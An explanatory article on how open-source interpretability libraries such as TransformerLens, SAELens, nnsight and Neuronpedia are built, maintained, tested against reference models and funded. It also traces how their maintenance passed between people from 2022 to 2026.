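# How open-source interpretability software is maintained and funded

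## The main tools and who looks after them

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. The network is usually a large language model, which turns text into lists of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next word. Training produces these computations by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until the predictions are good. Because no programmer wrote them, the model's developers understand them no better than anyone else.

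Outside the large AI companies, researchers do interpretability work mainly with free software: about a dozen code libraries and one big public website, Neuronpedia. Students, academics and independent researchers all depend on these tools, and often only one or two people maintain each one.

### Activations, hooks and sparse autoencoders

An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that a network computes internally while processing an input. The documentation of nnsight, a library for accessing activations, has an example with GPT-2, an old, small language model. The input is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". GPT-2 splits the phrase into ten pieces, and each layer produces 768 numbers for each piece. Some of those numbers make "Paris" the likely next word.

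A hook is a point in a model's code where a researcher can read or change activations as the model runs. Researchers read activations to see what a layer has computed, and change them to test whether the rest of the model relies on it. For example, a researcher can set the first layer's output to zero, let the later layers run on the altered values, and compare the new prediction with the old one.

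The 768 numbers come without labels, and a single one often responds to several unrelated things. Hence the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, which people then try to interpret. If x is the list of activations, the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed list of numbers, the pattern for one feature; each f is the strength of that feature on the current input; and b is a constant offset. Training pushes the sum towards x while keeping nearly all the f's at zero. One pre-trained SAE in the SAELens documentation rewrites a list of 2,304 numbers from Google's Gemma 2 model in terms of roughly 16,000 features. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is strong and try to name it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic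 tried the method on a one-layer model and extracted many interpretable features.

### What an open-source project consists of

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, copy and alter under the terms of a licence. A repository, usually on the website GitHub, stores the code and the history of every change to it. SAELens, Neuronpedia and several other tools use the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse the code, even commercially, as long as they keep the copyright notice.

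Most users install a release, a numbered version that someone has packaged and uploaded to an index such as PyPI, the main one for Python. Version 0.8.4 of nnsight, for example, went up on PyPI on 23 November 2026. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Bryce Meyer explained that the library moved to version 2.0 mainly because it was switching to strict semantic versioning, a convention under which the first number changes only when an update may break users' existing code.

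Users report problems or ask questions by opening an issue, a public post attached to the repository. Neuronpedia had 72 open issues in April 2026, according to its entry on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. A user who knows how to fix a fault can also send a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which a maintainer then accepts or rejects. Maintainers have the authority to accept changes and publish new versions, and they usually also fix faults and answer users.

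Anyone who disagrees with a maintainer, or can no longer find one, may copy the repository and develop the copy, called a fork, separately. Forks are common and often made on good terms. For example, David Chanin, who develops SAELens, has a fork of a rival library, dictionary_learning, listed on ecosyste.ms. But a fork starts without the original's users or its name on PyPI.

### Why the field wrote its own tools

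Companies that sell access to their models over the internet return text but not activations. Downloadable weights only partly solve this problem. Most models with downloadable weights run on PyTorch, a general-purpose library with simple hooks. In 2021, a researcher with a small model could manage with those hooks and a notebook (an interactive page for running code), but there was no obvious equivalent for a model too large for one machine.

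*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes Anthropic's internal interpretability tool, a server that loads a model across as many processors as it needs and lets researchers attach short functions to named "probe points" inside it. When the model runs, a function can save the activation it receives or return a different one for the model to continue with. Because the functions run on the server, a researcher who wants only each neuron's ten strongest responses over a million texts does not have to copy every activation out first. Garcon took about 1,000 lines of code on top of what Anthropic already had, and the team came to use it for essentially all its interpretability work. Anthropic did not publish the program, which Elhage and colleagues said was closely tied to the company's own model code and infrastructure, but they offered to talk to other labs that wanted to build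 something similar.

Neel Nanda, the second name on that document, later left Anthropic and tried independent research. In the TransformerLens README, the repository's introductory page, Nanda recalls becoming "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". Good public software existed for using and training models, but very little existed for examining their internals. Nanda wrote TransformerLens from scratch to fill that gap and to let people start in the field without the backing of an industrial lab, since many open problems need only a small model and a notebook. According to the credits, the interface of Garcon, a private tool Nanda had worked with, heavily inspired the core features.

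Naming was an obstacle as well as size, because developers of different models give the same parts different names. The layers of GPT-2 have one label in the code and those of Meta's LLaMA have another, so an experiment written for the first fails on the second. Clément Dumas complains of this "naming convention chaos" in nnterp's *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers* (2025). TransformerLens originally dealt with it by reimplementing each family of models in one common form, but somebody had to adapt every new architecture by hand, and the results could differ numerically from those of the original model. With nnsight, researchers work on the original code from Hugging Face, the company whose Transformers library contains most open models, so the behaviour is exact but the names are inconsistent. Dumas describes this trade-off and proposes a thin layer of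 common names on top of nnsight.

TransformerLens has since moved towards the same compromise. Its version 3 runs the Hugging Face weights unaltered by default and supports more than 9,000 models in over 50 architecture families. The old reimplementation is still available, but the maintainers have deprecated it, meaning they advise against using it and may remove it. The comparison with TransformerLens on nnterp's page is therefore partly out of date.

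### The projects in late 2026

Baukit and pyvene are closely related to TransformerLens, nnsight and nnterp. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, put together baukit as a personal kit for tracing and editing activations. Its README, in ecosyste.ms' *baukit*, refers readers to the code for full details. Bau now directs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the university project that produces nnsight. Pyvene comes from a group within Stanford's natural language processing group, as described in *Who are we?*. According to pyvene's *A Library for Understanding and Improving PyTorch Models via Interventions*, a researcher can save a change to a model's activations as a file and share it.

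There are at least three libraries for training SAEs: SAELens, dictionary_learning and one from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller released dictionary_learning with *Some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning*. Its third developer, Karvonen, recommends it in *Adam Karvonen's Shortform* to people who want to tinker, because a new type of SAE takes one file of about 350 lines and training six SAEs on Gemma 2 costs about $1.20. EleutherAI designed its library for large models. It computes activations during training and stores none on disk, which saves a great deal of space but makes repeated runs on the same data slower. The libraries differ in substance, but the groups still duplicate work, because each has to keep its own code working with a changing set of models.

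Captum and Lucid are older and come from a broader tradition. Facebook, now Meta, released Captum for PyTorch to measure how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Researchers at Google wrote Lucid for the rival framework TensorFlow to generate images that strongly activate a chosen neuron.

| Project | Purpose | First author | Present maintainer | Host | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
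| TransformerLens | Read and change activations under common names | Neel Nanda | Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson | TransformerLensOrg on GitHub | — |
| SAELens | Train, load and analyse SAEs | Joseph Bloom | David Chanin | Decode Research | Donations and grants to Decode |
| Neuronpedia | Browse features, trace circuits and steer models on a website | Johnny Lin | Johnny Lin | Decode Research; code on Lin's GitHub account | Grants and donations |
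| nnsight | Read and change activations in any PyTorch model, locally or remotely | Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman | NDIF team | Northeastern University | US National Science Foundation |
| nnterp | Common names on top of nnsight | Clément Dumas | Clément Dumas | NDIF's GitHub account | — |
| circuit-tracer | Compute graphs of how features influence one another | Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski | Michael Hanna (January 2026) | Anthropic, at release | Anthropic's Fellows programme, at release |
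| pyvene | Define, save and share changes to activations | Zhengxuan Wu | Stanford group | Stanford NLP on GitHub | — |
| baukit | Trace and edit activations | David Bau | David Bau | Bau's GitHub account | — |
| dictionary_learning | Train SAEs in easily altered code | Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller | Marks, Mueller and Adam Karvonen | Marks's GitHub account | — |
| EleutherAI's SAE library | Train SAEs on large models | EleutherAI researchers | EleutherAI | EleutherAI | — |
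| Captum | Attribute outputs to inputs and neurons | Narine Kokhlikyan and colleagues | — | Meta | Meta, at release |
| Lucid | Visualise what neurons respond to | Chris Olah and colleagues | — | Google | Google, at release |

A dash marks a cell with no confirmed entry, so a project with a dash under money may still have funding. For example, university researchers wrote pyvene, and Dumas had a post at the École Normale Supérieure Paris-Saclay and a place in MATS, a research training programme. Where a project does not name a maintainer, the table lists the people or group it credits with the work. The Captum and Lucid rows show where those libraries came from, not who maintains them now.

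Even for the better-documented rows, sources can conflict about who maintains a tool. The TransformerLens README lists Meyer and Larson as maintainers at the top but only Meyer in the credits. The top line is probably newer, since someone could easily add a colleague's name there and forget to update the credits. The PyPI page for SAELens 3.9.2, *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, lists Joseph Bloom and Chanin as maintainers, but the library has since reached version 6.

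Activity dates can also mislead. ecosyste.ms lists pyvene's last change as April 2025 and nnterp's as January 2026. It last checked each repository on the same day as that change, so neither record is evidence that work then stopped. The phrase "under active development" on pyvene's page doesn't prove that work continues either, because it stays there until somebody edits it.

Neuronpedia has the most complicated arrangements. According to its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), Decode Research builds and operates the site, and Ashgro is the fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that holds money and signs contracts for a project that isn't a legal entity. SAELens also belongs to Decode, which collects donations for the two tools together. Neuronpedia's front page credits several other supporters, including the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the Long-Term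 Future Fund and Anthropic. The site's code, however, is hosted under Johnny Lin's personal GitHub account.

### One request, traced through the tools

In January 2026, Neuronpedia users could request an attribution graph of how Google's Gemma 3 model arrived at an answer. The points in the graph are features, and the links show how strongly one feature influenced another. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might link features for Dallas to features for Texas, and those to the answer, Austin. Anthropic released the method in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) and warned that a graph reveals the model's steps only partially.

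The user saw a web page, while Neuronpedia's servers ran circuit-tracer, the library that computes the graph. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents this library. Circuit-tracer used nnsight to obtain Gemma 3's activations. The code for the Gemma 3 architecture came from Transformers, and PyTorch did the arithmetic. The graph also needed Gemma 3's weights and a set of transcoders, close relatives of SAEs, which somebody had to train for that particular model.

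Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that Neuronpedia could offer Gemma 3 circuits only after Hanna, Fiotto-Kaufman and Chanin had finished version 0.3.1 of circuit-tracer. Earlier versions worked with a short list of models, but this one accepted any model in Transformers, provided someone wrote a simple mapping between the model's names for its components and the names circuit-tracer uses. This single feature of Lin's website therefore required work from a former Anthropic fellow, a university engineer and the developer of SAELens, and it depended on two large libraries that none of them controlled.

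Faults are hard to locate in such a stack, and each layer has its own maintainers, so reporting a bug to the wrong ones wastes their time. In the bug-reporting instructions for nnterp, Dumas asks users to first reproduce the fault in the smallest possible program, then try the same thing in nnsight alone, and check that Transformers can load the model at all. If the nnsight version fails too, the report should go to the nnsight team.

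By the end of August, Neuronpedia had moved all its production work, including circuit tracing, to its own new engine (Lin, 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*). Neuronpedia's *Introduction* confirms that the site's models run on it. The engine depends on vLLM, a library for running language models at high speed, so Neuronpedia has largely replaced one set of outside dependencies with another.

### Code, service and people

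The code, the hosted service or the team behind a tool can fail while the other two continue, so "alive" or "dead" may not describe the tool as a whole.

Code can break even while its maintainers are active and its servers are running. For example, if the developers of Transformers rename a part of Gemma 3, a mapping that uses the old name stops working. Users may still be able to run an old release if they keep old versions of all its dependencies, but they then cannot use models that need newer versions.

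A hosted service needs machines and someone to pay for them. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of the site's code and four terabytes of data, so both would survive a shutdown. But the links in researchers' work to individual features would break, and people without a suitable processor would be cut off until someone rented hardware, loaded the data and ran the site. With the nnsight library, users can run the same experiment on their own computer or, by changing one setting, on NDIF's servers, whose computing capacity comes from the Delta system at the University of Illinois. Without NDIF, experiments on small models could continue, but researchers without large machines would lose access to large models.

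The loss of a maintainer is harder to see from outside. The package still installs and the site still loads, but pull requests and questions go unanswered, and no one adds support for new models. A newcomer has permission under the licence to take over the code, but may not have the password to the package index or know why the code was written the way it was.

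## What the upkeep consists of

Much of the work on an interpretability library is responding to changes and requests from outside the project. AI companies release models with new designs, and the developers of PyTorch and Transformers change the code that the library runs on. Users report faults, ask questions and expect last year's experiments to keep running. The work is easiest to follow in TransformerLens, whose maintainers have published two long release announcements and a detailed guide for contributors.

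| Cause of work | What the maintainer does | What users see if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| New model architecture | Writes or reviews code for it, and tests it | The model does not load |
| Change in an upstream dependency | Adapts the library, or limits the versions it accepts | Crashes, or wrong results with no error |
| Numerical fault | Compares the output with a reference and traces the difference | Results that look normal but are wrong |
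| Change that breaks users' code | Keeps old names working for a time and explains how to migrate | Old experiments fail after an update |
| Documentation | Revises guides and examples along with the code | Instructions that do not fit the installed version |
| User support | Answers issues and reviews pull requests | Silence |
| Releases | Tests, packages, uploads and describes each version | Fixes that exist in the repository but not in the package people install |

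### New architectures

An architecture is the design that a family of models shares, including its parts, their order, and the arithmetic each part performs. Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens rewrote every model into a common form, a class named HookedTransformer. For each new architecture, a contributor had to reproduce the arithmetic inside that class, convert the weights to the class's layout, and check the output against the original model's.

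Larson (2026) calls adding models the biggest problem in both versions in *TransformerLens 3.0*. Support for models lagged behind the field, and requests for them piled up in the issue tracker. By the time version 2.0 came out, Meyer had found that many people did not know how to add a model, and that contributors had no easy way to show that their results matched Hugging Face's. Meyer listed three possible remedies: a general wrapper around Hugging Face models, plugins published outside the project, and more modular configurations. Meyer thought it very likely that none of these would be the solution, but version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, uses the first.

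The wrapper, TransformerBridge, keeps Hugging Face's own implementation of the model. Each architecture needs an adapter, a piece of code that maps the model's parts onto TransformerLens's common names and hooks. According to TransformerLens's *Contributing*, writing one mostly means finding each part in the Hugging Face code, entering its location, and adding rules for any weights with an unusual layout. The contributor then has to add the adapter to several lists in four files. Forgetting one file makes the package fail to import, and forgetting another makes the loader reject the model as unsupported. An automated test compares the main lists and reports which one lacks the new entry.

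TransformerLens supported roughly two dozen model families at version 2.0, and 48 architectures and 9,000 models at version 3.0, by Larson's count. Meyer put the number of models at 200 for version 2 on Manifund's page for a grant to fund the rewrite, *transformerlens bridge funding*. Coverage had grown to more than 15,000 models in over 140 families by September 2026, according to the README in a copy of the repository from that month, TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*.

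The number of supported models can grow much faster than the number of adapters because an adapter contains no particular model's size or weights. The library reads those from the model's own files, so one adapter serves every model whose configuration file names the same architecture. If somebody retrains a Llama model on legal texts, for example, TransformerLens usually needs no new code to support it. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* reports that since version 4, Transformers has gone from 40 architectures to over 400, while the number of compatible models has gone from about 1,000 to over 750,000. A tenfold increase in work is still a problem for a maintainer, but if each model needed its own code, the increase would be about 750-fold and unmanageable.

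Some of the work still has to be done separately for each model. Closely related models often differ in how they prepare text, such as whether they put a special marker before the first word, so contributors have to check each one. The project can list a model as supported even if no one has tested it. In July 2026 its registry listed 15,585 supported models, but only 1,109 had passed verification.

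### Testing against a reference model

The maintainers test their version of a model against Hugging Face's by giving both the same input and comparing the logits, the raw scores for every possible next word. A new adapter needs a quick structural test that uses no weights and, if a small enough real model exists, a test of its logits on that model. A longer verification program then runs four checks on a text model. The adapter must score 100% on agreement with Hugging Face, and at least 75% each on whether the hooks work and whether the weights survive processing. The fourth check, on the quality of the generated text, never causes a failure.

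Two correct implementations of the same model rarely agree to the last digit, because computers round at every step and the steps may come in a different order. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives the maintainers' tolerances. With 32-bit numbers and the simplest attention code, the largest difference in the output is typically below 0.00005, and a difference of 0.0001 or more is suspicious. If the result is doubtful, the contributor repeats the comparison with 64-bit numbers, which shrinks rounding error by about eight orders of magnitude but leaves the error from a bug the same size. The contributor then compares the two versions stage by stage, from the first layer to the last, to find the earliest point where they disagree. The first cause on the maintainers' list is a wrong setting in the position encoding, the arithmetic that represents word order.

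The right error tolerance varies by model. A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text through only a few of its sub-networks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones it uses. In half-precision tests of Mixtral, one such model, the error in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002, according to TransformerLens' *Special Cases*.

Numerical faults are the hardest for users to notice, because the model still runs and may still write sensible text. The old design produced many of them. In the release note for TransformerLens 2.2.0, the maintainers announced much better accuracy across all models and urged everyone to update, according to a copy kept by Safety, a company that scans Python packages for vulnerabilities. Anyone who didn't update kept studying a slightly inaccurate copy of their model. Later fixes were narrower. TransformerLens' *Releases* lists a fix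 for strange output from the Bloom models in version 2.9.0 and a correction to Llama's position encoding in 2.15.1.

Wrapping the original model removes the main source of such faults, but TransformerBridge still recomputes parts of the attention step for some architectures so that researchers can reach the values inside it. According to the September copy of the repository, the recomputation for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 wrongly used Llama's method of encoding position, and the logits were off by as much as 13.6.

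Tests can also miss a fault because they use the wrong model. For Arcee's Trinity architecture, a tiny model with random weights passed every check. The real six-billion-parameter model then passed three of the four checks but failed the one for weight processing, with an average prediction error of 10.87 instead of the correct 2.34. In the same batch of work, the contributors found that the GLM adapter crashed in one mode. Their verification runs had missed the crash because the only comparison that used that mode was switched off.

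### Changes in upstream dependencies

According to Dumas, version 4.54 of Transformers, released in 2025, changed the form in which the layers of Qwen and Llama models return their activations. This caused bugs in many interpretability experiments without producing an error message.

The update made a small change to what a layer returned. Before it, a layer returned a tuple, a Python bundle of several values, with the activations first, so researchers wrote `output[0]` to get them. Afterwards, the layer returned the activations directly, as a block of numbers covering every text in the batch, and `output[0]` selected only the first text. The expression is valid Python in both cases, so a researcher who meant to alter a layer for 32 texts would alter it for one, and might conclude that the layer hardly mattered.

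Dumas's library, nnterp, caught the change on the first day. Each time a user loads a model, nnterp checks that the outputs have the expected shape and that an intervention changes the result. Its common names for layer outputs also give users the same thing whichever form the model returns. Examples in documentation are more vulnerable to such changes. An older nnsight README reads GPT-2's last layer with `output[0]`, while the current PyPI page describes a GPT-2 layer's output as a plain block of numbers. Under a recent version of Transformers, the old example would still run, but its result would lack the batch dimension.

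Version 5 of Transformers, released in January 2026, required much broader repairs. One pull request to TransformerLens handled a renamed setting for position encoding, a different shape for the scores that mixture-of-experts models use to choose sub-networks, a change in how the software turns numbers back into text, and the removal of a variable that held the location of downloaded models. The contributors also had to revise tests and example notebooks and keep everything working with version 4.

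Some models come with code that their developers wrote for version 4 of the Transformers library and may never update. This code calls three functions that version 5 no longer has. TransformerLens restores them by altering the user's installed copy of Transformers in memory. The maintainers document this workaround in the `transformer_lens.model_bridge.compat` module. They warn that the alteration lasts for the whole Python session, so a mistake in it would affect every model the user loads afterwards, and they state when the workaround can be deleted.

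Upstream changes now also arrive more often. With version 5, Hugging Face said it would publish minor releases every week instead of every five weeks, according to NewReleases' *pypi transformers 5.0.0*. The actual pace has been slower, at one release every twelve or thirteen days, based on the listing of version 5.22.0 by 29 October in Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Most releases probably need no response, but after version 5.13 TransformerLens had to correct its layer names for the Mamba models.

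TransformerLens 3 is more exposed to changes in Hugging Face's code than versions 1 and 2 were. Those versions loaded weights and settings from Hugging Face but did the computation themselves, so a change in what a Llama layer returns could not affect them. Version 3 runs Hugging Face's layers directly. The maintainers therefore have much less work to do for each new architecture, but any Hugging Face release can require smaller fixes.

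Maintainers can postpone upkeep with a ceiling, a rule that stops users from installing the library together with a newer version of a dependency. TransformerLens had one for PyTorch until version 2.14.1. A ceiling prevents crashes, but it also stops users from installing the library alongside any package that needs the newer version.

### Breaking changes and version numbers

Maintainers' own changes can also break users' code, usually by renaming or removing something. Under semantic versioning, maintainers raise the first part of a version number such as 2.15.1 for a breaking change, the middle part for an addition, and the last part for a bug fix.

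TransformerLens did not follow this rule in its early years. While updating old demonstrations, Meyer found that earlier contributors had renamed several items during the 1.x series, so code written for version 1.0 could break by 1.17. Meyer decided that tracing every change was not worth the time and released 2.0 as a fresh start, promising that any code that worked with 2.0 would work with every later 2.x version. If a maintainer renamed something, the old name would keep working until the next major version. Two features were already due for removal, and the maintainers kept both until 3.0.

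The promise covers names and formats but not numerical results. Version 2.2.0 changed the results of models across the library, yet it counted as a minor update under the rule. The promise also didn't cover Python versions. The release note for 2.3.0, in Safety's *Transformer-lens*, ended official support for Python 3.8 and advised people who needed it to stay on 2.3.0 or an earlier release. Anyone reproducing an old result should therefore install the exact version the original researcher used.

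### The price of version 3

The most consequential break in version 3.0 concerns weights. HookedTransformer changed a model's weights on loading to make them easier to analyse. Most layers begin by normalising their input to a standard scale, which gives x̂. They then multiply each number by a learned scale γ, add a learned offset β, and pass the result to a matrix W with its own offset b. HookedTransformer merged these steps:

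W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b = (W diag(γ)) x̂ + (Wβ + b)

Here ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number, and diag(γ) is the matrix that performs the same multiplication. The two sides are equal, so the model's predictions stay the same. But the activation that enters the matrix is γ ⊙ x̂ + β on the left and only x̂ on the right. HookedTransformer also shifted some weights to make them average zero, which changed other activations.

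By default, TransformerBridge does not process a model's weights as the old loading command did. In their migration guide, the TransformerLens maintainers call this the biggest change in behaviour. A researcher who only replaces the old loading command with the new one gets the same predicted probabilities but different activations, with no error. An SAE trained on the old activations could then give misleading features. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old processing.

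Hooks also have new names. The point where activations enter the first layer used to be `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` and is now `blocks.0.hook_in`. Aliases translate the old names, so existing notebooks still work. Larson intends to keep the aliases throughout the 3.x series but notes that they have "a real maintenance cost", and may remove them in version 4.0.

A few options disappeared, including those for spreading a model over several processors and for loading only its first layers. Larson asked anyone who had relied on them to open an issue describing how they used them. Work on multi-processor loading was under way by the summer, when the project accepted a change to let TransformerBridge load models across several graphics processors.

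Keeping both systems adds maintenance work, because someone who changes a feature in HookedTransformer usually has to make the same change in TransformerBridge. The contributor guide lists drift between the two as a steady source of bugs. As of June 2026, the maintainers had also switched off HookedTransformer's end-to-end tests because the tests interfered with one another, and the guide warns that changes to the class therefore go in "essentially untested" at that level. Users who stay on the old system to avoid disruption are relying on the less tested half of the library. The extra work will end only when the maintainers can delete HookedTransformer, which they plan to do in the next major version.

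### Documentation, support and releases

Documentation can get ahead of the software that users have installed. Before version 2.0, contributors' changes went straight into the main copy of TransformerLens's code, and a program built the online documentation from that copy, so readers found instructions for functions that their installed version did not yet have. Meyer set up a separate development copy for new work and now updates the main one only for a release. Many documentation examples also run as automated tests, so an example that no longer works fails its test.

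Support consists of written replies, code review and conversation. In Meyer's first month, the project merged around 30 pull requests from about 20 people, many of whom had waited a long time for an answer, but the issue tracker was still full afterwards. Meyer also spoke to around a dozen users to learn what they needed, and Larson has offered calls and planned a permanent survey. This work doesn't produce code directly, but contributors write many of the fixes and new model ports, and they have little reason to send more if their first pull request gets no reply.

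Someone with the right passwords has to do the routine work of publishing a release. nnterp's instructions on PyPI are to mark the version in the repository, build the package, upload it and run the tests. TransformerLens also has release notes, which a maintainer writes by going through the accepted pull requests. Many of the tests download models from Hugging Face, which limits the number of requests, so the system retries a failed test twice before reporting a failure.

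Small releases can matter as much as large ones. Version 2.9.1 of TransformerLens added a single dependency, which the library needed after a third-party package changed. Until a maintainer publishes such a fix, people who install the library in the usual way get the faulty version.

### Cutting scope

Maintainers can also reduce the work by supporting fewer features. HookedSAETransformer, a class for inserting sparse autoencoders into a running model, was added in Meyer's first month. Just before version 2.0, Meyer removed it and sent users to SAELens, whose developers had their own implementation. Few people can have depended on such a new class, and a major version was the right time to remove it.

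The work of keeping up with new kinds of SAE moved from TransformerLens to SAELens, and the two projects stopped maintaining the same feature twice. The class that connects the two libraries is now in SAELens, so its developers have to follow changes in TransformerLens. They have limited that dependence by making the SAEs themselves work with any PyTorch model, including through nnsight or plain Transformers.

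Hugging Face made a similar but larger cut when it dropped support for TensorFlow and Flax, two alternatives to PyTorch, from version 5 of Transformers. But removing code from a library can create work for the projects that depend on it, as the three missing functions did for TransformerLens.

New features also tend to replace those that maintainers remove. By August 2026 TransformerLens included another analysis method, the Jacobian lens. One contributor submitted a pull request to let it read an additional file format. The request went through several rounds of review, and Larson's comments led to corrections to the code, tests and documentation.

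## How a library passes from one maintainer to the next

Larson, who reviewed that pull request, is at least the fourth person to maintain TransformerLens since 2022. SAELens has also continued without its original author. In both cases, the new maintainers needed several things that an open-source licence can't provide.

### What has to change hands

A new maintainer needs authority to accept changes and publish releases, credentials for the package index, knowledge of the design, contact with users, and an income.

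Authority over a library depends partly on whether its GitHub repository belongs to a personal account or an organisation. A personal account has one owner, who can let other people change the code but keeps control of the repository. An organisation can have several owners, so one can leave without anyone having to move the code.

PyPI has its own permissions, so a person who can change the code on GitHub can't necessarily publish a release. Some projects get around this with an automated release job that holds the PyPI credential. Automated tests may need credentials too. Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests* includes two requests from Meyer in early 2025 about a Hugging Face access token, one titled "Ci hf token empty".

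Documentation preserves some knowledge of a library's design. In TransformerLens' *Getting Started*, Nanda explains that the original library used a single implementation for many GPT-style models so that researchers could run the same experiment on another model by changing its name. The code was hard to read because it had to cover every variation, and Nanda advises newcomers to start with a separate, minimal version of GPT-2 that uses the same internal names. Other knowledge comes only with practice, such as the "tacit knowledge" Bloom shared in a post accompanying the release of a set of SAEs for GPT-2 and their training code.

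Users need to know whom to ask, and a maintainer needs to know what users are trying to do. Much of this contact happens in a Slack group chat for open-source interpretability. The invitation link also needs maintenance; according to the release notes in TransformerLens's repository, Nanda fixed a broken one in version 2.7.1.

A maintainer's funding is harder to pass on than the library itself. Grants usually go to a named person for a fixed period, so the successor has to find new ones.

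### TransformerLens from Nanda to Meyer

Nanda created the TransformerLens repository on 26 August 2022, according to ecosyste.ms. The library was first called EasyTransformer, and the installation command in its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* contains the address of Nanda's personal GitHub account. By 22 May 2024 the repository belonged to an organisation account, TransformerLensOrg, though the move may have happened much earlier.

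Bloom was a maintainer before then. In a profile on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, Bloom claimed to be "one of two current maintainers of TransformerLens" but did not name the other. The profile is undated, but in it Bloom was still describing research on reinforcement learning, and a progress report on the same page dates the switch to SAEs to around the end of 2023. Bloom therefore probably shared the job during 2023.

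Bloom had studied computational biology, worked for two years as a data scientist at a company that studied proteins, and then become an independent AI researcher living on donations. In the progress report, Bloom describes work on an AI that moves around a grid, on how a language model represents spelling, and on SAEs, but does not mention maintaining TransformerLens. Bloom therefore seems to have maintained the library in addition to doing the research that donors were paying for.

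At the end of March 2024, Bloom asked Meyer about taking over as primary maintainer. Meyer was a software engineer with nearly 15 years' experience in work ranging from embedded computing to designing programming interfaces, and had been getting more involved in AI safety for about nine months. Meyer started part time at the beginning of April.

With help from volunteers, Meyer cleared the backlog of pull requests within a month. The project merged roughly 30 of them, including support for the Mixtral and Llama 3 models. Such a backlog is particularly wasteful because volunteers have already written the code, but users can't benefit from it until somebody with authority reads and accepts it.

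The issue tracker took longer. Meyer planned to sort all the issues within another month and fix the easy ones, but ecosyste.ms still listed 78 open issues on 22 May. By early 2025, many of them had labels for type and difficulty, such as "model-request" and "complexity-moderate".

A mentee, Fabian Degen, also regularly helped Meyer. The latest 100 issues and pull requests that ecosyste.ms listed in early 2025 covered about four months and included 77 pull requests. Meyer opened 33 of these and Degen 23, nearly three-quarters between them. Meyer made all eight requests to publish a new version. Degen, now a master's student at Oxford working on AI agents, claims to rank fourth among the library's all-time contributors.

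### From Meyer to Larson

Larson had much longer to prepare than Meyer. Larson is a software engineer with a decade of experience, mostly in business software, and had worked with Meyer on several complex projects in a previous job. Meyer introduced Larson to TransformerLens. Larson followed the work on version 3 from the summer of 2025, began contributing that autumn, and became primary maintainer in February 2026. Larson writes that Meyer needed "to take a step back" but gives no reason.

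The project was being redesigned at the time. In a 2025 update on Manifund, Meyer reported that the first test version covered about 90% of what people did with version 2, and promised not to publish the final version until it covered everything. If Meyer had left then without a successor, users would have had an unfinished new system and an old one that the maintainers planned to replace.

Larson had already spent months with the new code, and Meyer remained available to answer questions. In the 3.0 announcement, about two months after the hand-off, Larson calls Meyer's help "invaluable" and credits Meyer with much of the design. During those two months Larson also accepted contributions to version 2, so its users did not have to wait for version 3. The repository already belonged to an organisation, so nobody had to move it.

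Larson's start was probably smoother than Meyer's for several reasons, not only the overlap. Larson took over from a professional engineer who had spent nearly two years tidying the code and organising its tests, while Meyer had taken over from researchers.

### SAELens from Bloom to Chanin

Bloom wrote SAELens for their own research. Around the beginning of 2024, as a fellow in the MATS training programme under Nanda, Bloom combined parts of several open-source libraries into one for training SAEs. Bloom used it mainly on the smallest version of GPT-2. Training one SAE could take 12 hours at about $3 an hour.

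Chanin became a maintainer while Bloom was still maintaining the library. *SAE Lens* (Bloom and Chanin, 2024) lists the two of them as maintainers and links to the code under Bloom's personal account. Bloom also mentored the project that produced *A is for Absorption*, a paper on a flaw in SAEs, and Nanda has praised Chanin's work on it.

By about late 2024, Bloom had stopped maintaining TransformerLens and had co-founded Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. A funding application from that time, in *Compositionality and Ambiguity* by Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, lists Bloom as the author of SAELens and a previous maintainer of TransformerLens. By April 2025, Bloom was running a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and described co-founding Decode as a previous job. Bloom is now Head of Model Transparency, according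 to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*.

Curt Tigges, another of the library's credited developers, also left Decode. In a Manifund comment, Nanda describes Tigges as the main person there with a research background and regrets Tigges's departure. Nanda wrote the comment while funding an application that Nanda had asked Chanin to submit. Nanda's list of donations on Manifund indicates that this grant was made in 2025, some time after the one Nanda made for Meyer's work, so Tigges had left by then.

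Chanin now leads development. In an April 2026 update, Neuronpedia credits Chanin alone with SAELens's latest addition, a benchmark for testing SAEs. The code had moved from Bloom's account to Decode Research's by February 2026. SAELens is Decode's only public repository on GitHub, and Decode keeps its membership there private, so outsiders can't see who has authority over the code.

### Credits lag behind the facts

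The list of maintainers in a project's README is often out of date. One version of the TransformerLens README mentions a feature added in Meyer's first month but still lists Bloom as maintainer. In February 2026, a description of SAELens on the website SourcePulse listed Bloom, Tigges, Anthony Duong and Chanin as maintainers, though Bloom had been at the UK institute for at least ten months and Tigges had left Decode.

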